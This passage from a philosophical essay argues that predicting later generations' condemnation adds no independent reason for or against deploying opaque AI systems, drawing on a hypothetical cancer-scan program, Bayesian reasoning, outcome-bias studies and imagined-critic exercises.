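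Drug regulation provides a longer record on a related question. After the thalidomide disaster, the United States tightened its drug law in 1962, the European Economic Community required approval before sale in 1965, and Britain passed its Medicines Act in 1968. Few people now want to go back to selling drugs without such checks. These governments were mostly reacting to the same disaster, so their decisions weren't very independent. But if this history is evidence for anything, it supports testing a product before people use it, rather than the fourth premise's demand that we wait until somebody understands it.

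### Votes that nobody has cast yet

Green leaves future voters out of his elections. We can only guess their votes from today's evidence, so counting those votes too would count that evidence twice.

Suppose the head of the health service thinks there is a 60% chance that it would be wrong to let the scan reader judge scans on its own. She also thinks that people in 2076 will have a 90% chance of judging this correctly, whatever the truth is. The chance that they will condemn the decision is then

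0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

If she could read their verdict, it would help her a great deal. A condemnation would raise her estimate from 60% to 93% (0.54 ÷ 0.58), and approval would lower it to 14% (0.06 ÷ 0.42). But she can't read it, and has to weigh each possible verdict by how likely she thinks it is:

0.58 × 0.93 + 0.42 × 0.14 = 0.60

She ends up with the 60% she started with. Her prediction that later people will probably condemn the decision came from her own doubts about it, so it can't add to them.

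She could learn from a forecast if it relied on evidence she hadn't considered. Suppose a historian has studied how people's views of medical machines change as they learn more, and convinces her that the chance of condemnation is 80%. Her estimate should then rise to about 77%. But the new evidence is the historian's study, which exists today and others can check. If he expects condemnation only because somebody will make a popular film about a scandal, her estimate should stay at 60%.

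This is also a problem for people who don't believe history has a direction. According to *Making Sense of the Right Side of History* (2022), people often think the "right side of history" argument relies on an independent trajectory that guides history, and critics reply that history doesn't work that way. The article offers an interpretation that doesn't need a trajectory, but argues that this version also fails.

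Someone could make the argument without assuming a trajectory, by claiming only that people in 2076 will be better judges because they will have 50 more years of evidence and most of them will have no money in today's AI companies. That may well be true, but it is of little use without their verdict. Hearing that a better doctor would know the answer doesn't help a patient decide whether to have an operation if she can't reach that doctor. If the doctor is arriving next week, she may have a good reason to wait, depending on what a week's delay would do to her health. Similarly, the health service may have a good reason to wait a year for a study, but hardly a good reason to wait 50 years for people in 2076 to judge.

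### What will later generations condemn?

Our own opinions of the past don't support the second premise, that later generations will condemn those who deployed systems nobody understood. Hardly anyone today condemns the surgeons who first used ether or the doctors who first vaccinated people against smallpox, although none of them could explain why their treatments worked. People admire Frances Kelsey for holding up thalidomide, but they criticise the Viennese doctors whose reasons for rejecting handwashing included Semmelweis's inability to explain why it worked. People seem to care less about whether someone understood a treatment than about whether they tested it and listened to warnings, and how things turned out.

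We should probably expect later generations to condemn us for something. The philosopher Evan Williams argued in 2015 that we are very likely doing something terribly wrong without knowing it, since almost every earlier society was. But this doesn't show which practice is wrong. It could be using opaque AI, withholding it, or something that nobody is arguing about.

A supporter of faster deployment can use the same argument with a different second premise, that later generations will condemn those who held back systems that could have saved lives. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI down will lead to deaths, and called deaths that the missing AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He was making a moral claim rather than predicting later opinion, but some people in 2076 might agree with him and ask why the health service left cancers undiagnosed because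 it couldn't explain how a program worked.

The two arguments share their first and third premises, so the appeal to history doesn't favour either side. They differ in the second premise, and which version is true depends largely on whether the systems turn out well. If the health service knew that, it could decide without appealing to the judgment of later generations.

Later blame is also a poor measure of harm, because some victims are much easier to identify than others. In the earlier example, doctors miss 100 cancers a year and the program misses 60. Suppose the doctors would have caught 20 of those 60. If the service switches to the program, it will find 60 cancers that the doctors would have missed and miss 20 that they would have found. The 20 patients whose cancers are missed can find out and complain, while most of the 60 whose cancers are found will never know that the doctors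 would have missed them. A service that wanted to avoid blame might keep the doctors, even though 40 more people a year would have their cancers missed.

When there is a small chance of an enormous loss, which is where the case for caution is often most convincing, the wish to be on the right side of history may instead bias decisions towards taking the risk. In the earlier example of a program with a 5% chance of a hidden flaw, it was better to wait for a study if the irreversible loss was large enough. But there is a 95% chance that the program is sound, in which case people looking back will see a year's delay that achieved nothing. A health service that cared only about looking right afterwards would therefore deploy the program.

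### Judging a decision by its result

Later generations will know how our decisions turned out, which can make them worse judges of whether we decided well. Baron and Hershey tested this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) by asking 20 University of Pennsylvania students to rate 15 medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

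In one case, a 55-year-old man had given up work because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from age 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His doctor decided to go ahead. The students read two versions of the case, far apart in the questionnaire, one in which the man lived and one in which he died. The instructions included a reminder to judge the quality of the thinking behind the decision.

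The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions. The true effect may be larger, because many students said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no, but as a group they had still given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

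Twenty students is a small sample, but in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the test online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version of the bypass case. The table gives the average ratings from both studies.

| Who decided to operate | Study | Operation succeeded | Operation failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor | 1988 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
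| Doctor | 2023 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1988 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Patient | 2023 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

A bad outcome lowered the ratings but didn't always turn approval into disapproval. In the larger study, people on average still thought the doctor was right to operate on a man who died. Only 44 participants said they shouldn't take the outcome into account, and even they gave higher ratings after a success. Most people in 2076 may not even try to ignore the outcome.

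People who wait face the same bias. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man could take 200 dollars or an 80% chance of 300. Participants rated his choice on a scale from −30 to 30. Taking the 200 dollars got an average rating of 15.1 when he later learned that he would have lost the gamble, but only 9.3 when he learned that he would have won. Doctors rarely find out what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment. But if the health service waits while a neighbouring country uses the scan reader successfully, people will be able to see what the service missed.

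Outcomes can still be fair evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. If a program misses 300 cancers at one hospital, we can reasonably suspect that somebody skipped a test. Baron and Hershey note that governments don't usually hold inquiries into policies that turned out well. But once investigators have read the hospital's records, they can judge the decision directly. If the records show thorough tests that found no problem, the missed cancers were probably bad luck.

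Even with the records, an inquiry may judge too harshly. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who know how something ended overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. Baron and Hershey point out that this could combine with outcome bias and make people's judgments even more unfair. A critic in 2076 might think that anyone could have spotted a flaw that no test available in 2026 would have found.

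### When nobody is left to judge

The verdict of later generations may also come too late to do any good. *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, a Financial Times column reprinted in the Irish Times in September 2026, describes three ways the present worries about AI could end. They may turn out to be grossly exaggerated. A disaster that people survive may lead to strict regulation, as the thalidomide disaster did for drugs in Britain in the 1960s. Or something truly catastrophic may happen, and then it won't help anyone that the warnings were right.

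The column argues that slowing AI down is rational now because the risks are unknown, perhaps huge, and hard to contain. It doesn't rely on the approval of later generations, and if the argument is good, it doesn't need that approval for support.

If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to condemn the people who built it, so the second premise would be false. The argument would then give no reason to avoid the outcome that some supporters of caution fear most.

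Survivors may also underestimate how dangerous the past was. Suppose people take ten separate risks with new technologies, each with a 5% chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Survivors will see that all ten turned out well, and may conclude that the people who urged caution were on the wrong side of history. They would be wrong, because the ten risks together had about a 40% chance of killing everyone.

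Fear of later blame may make people somewhat more careful today, but most of those deciding about AI now will be retired or dead in 2076. A hospital manager has more reason to fear a court case next year. Fear of blame may also lead people to avoid the harms that others will notice instead of the largest ones, as the example of the 20 visible victims shows.

### What an imagined critic is good for

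A better way to use later generations is to imagine explaining a decision to them. The people who decide whether to deploy a system often work for the same organisation, read the same reports and will profit from the same launch. A critic reading the minutes of their meetings 50 years later would share none of those interests. If the system had harmed people, "We wanted to launch before our competitor" would be hard to defend to her, even though it may have sounded like a good reason in the meeting.

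Philosophers have long used imaginary critics like this. In 1759 Adam Smith advised people to look at their own conduct as an impartial spectator would. Smith's spectator didn't have to live in the future, and a stranger or a patient whom the system might harm could fill the same role. A critic from the future has the advantage that nobody can influence her with flattery or a job offer.

In 2010 the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah offered a more specific version, suggesting three signs that later generations will condemn a practice: people have already heard the arguments against it, its defenders appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity instead of making moral arguments, and its supporters avoid learning facts that would trouble them. An AI company would show all three if it knew the objections to its product, replied only that its rivals would release one anyway, and signed contracts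 that forbade outside tests. A health service that published its error rates and answered its critics would show only the first.

Appiah's signs would be useful even if his predictions were wrong. They describe faults we can see today, such as ignoring an objection or refusing to look at evidence, which are faults whatever people think of them in 2076.

Imagining the future can also help people notice risks. The psychologist Gary Klein recommends an exercise he calls a premortem, in which a team assumes its project has failed and each member writes down why. The health service could ask its staff to suppose it is 2031 and the scan reader has missed 300 cancers at one hospital. Somebody might suggest that the hospital bought a new scanner or that an update changed how the program handles dense tissue, and the service could test both possibilities before using the program. A 1989 study by Deborah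 Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave fuller explanations of an event when asked to treat it as certain. It made little difference whether they imagined the event in the past or in the future.

The imagined critic should examine decisions to wait as carefully as decisions to go ahead. An official might delay the scan reader because he would be blamed for a cancer it missed but not for one a doctor missed. That motive would be as hard to defend to the critic as the company's wish to launch first.

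We also owe something to the people who will live with our decisions. Some of the consequences, such as a lasting shortage of radiologists, will reach patients in 2050. The harm to those patients is a reason for caution whatever they think of us, and it would be just as good a reason if they never found out who made the decision.

The service can at least help people judge it fairly later by keeping its test results, its staff's objections, its reasons for overruling them, and a copy of each version of the program it used. If something goes wrong, people can then see whether the service was careless or unlucky, rather than guess from the result. By writing down its reasons, the service also accepts responsibility for the standards it chose. Popper believed that appeals to history let people avoid this responsibility, but that "we bear the ultimate responsibility even for the standards we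 choose".

The imagined critic therefore helps people check the reasons they already have, but doesn't give them a new one. Whether the chance of a hidden flaw and the harm it could do justify waiting doesn't depend on what later generations think. Predicting their dismay adds no further reason to wait, because they would be dismayed either by those same facts or by a mistake about them. Green's converging votes can be a separate reason, but only once people have formed those opinions, and they have hardly begun to form them about opaque AI. Once the health service has weighed the cancers the program would miss, the chance of a flaw and the harm from delay, it shouldn't count later generations' disapproval as a further harm.
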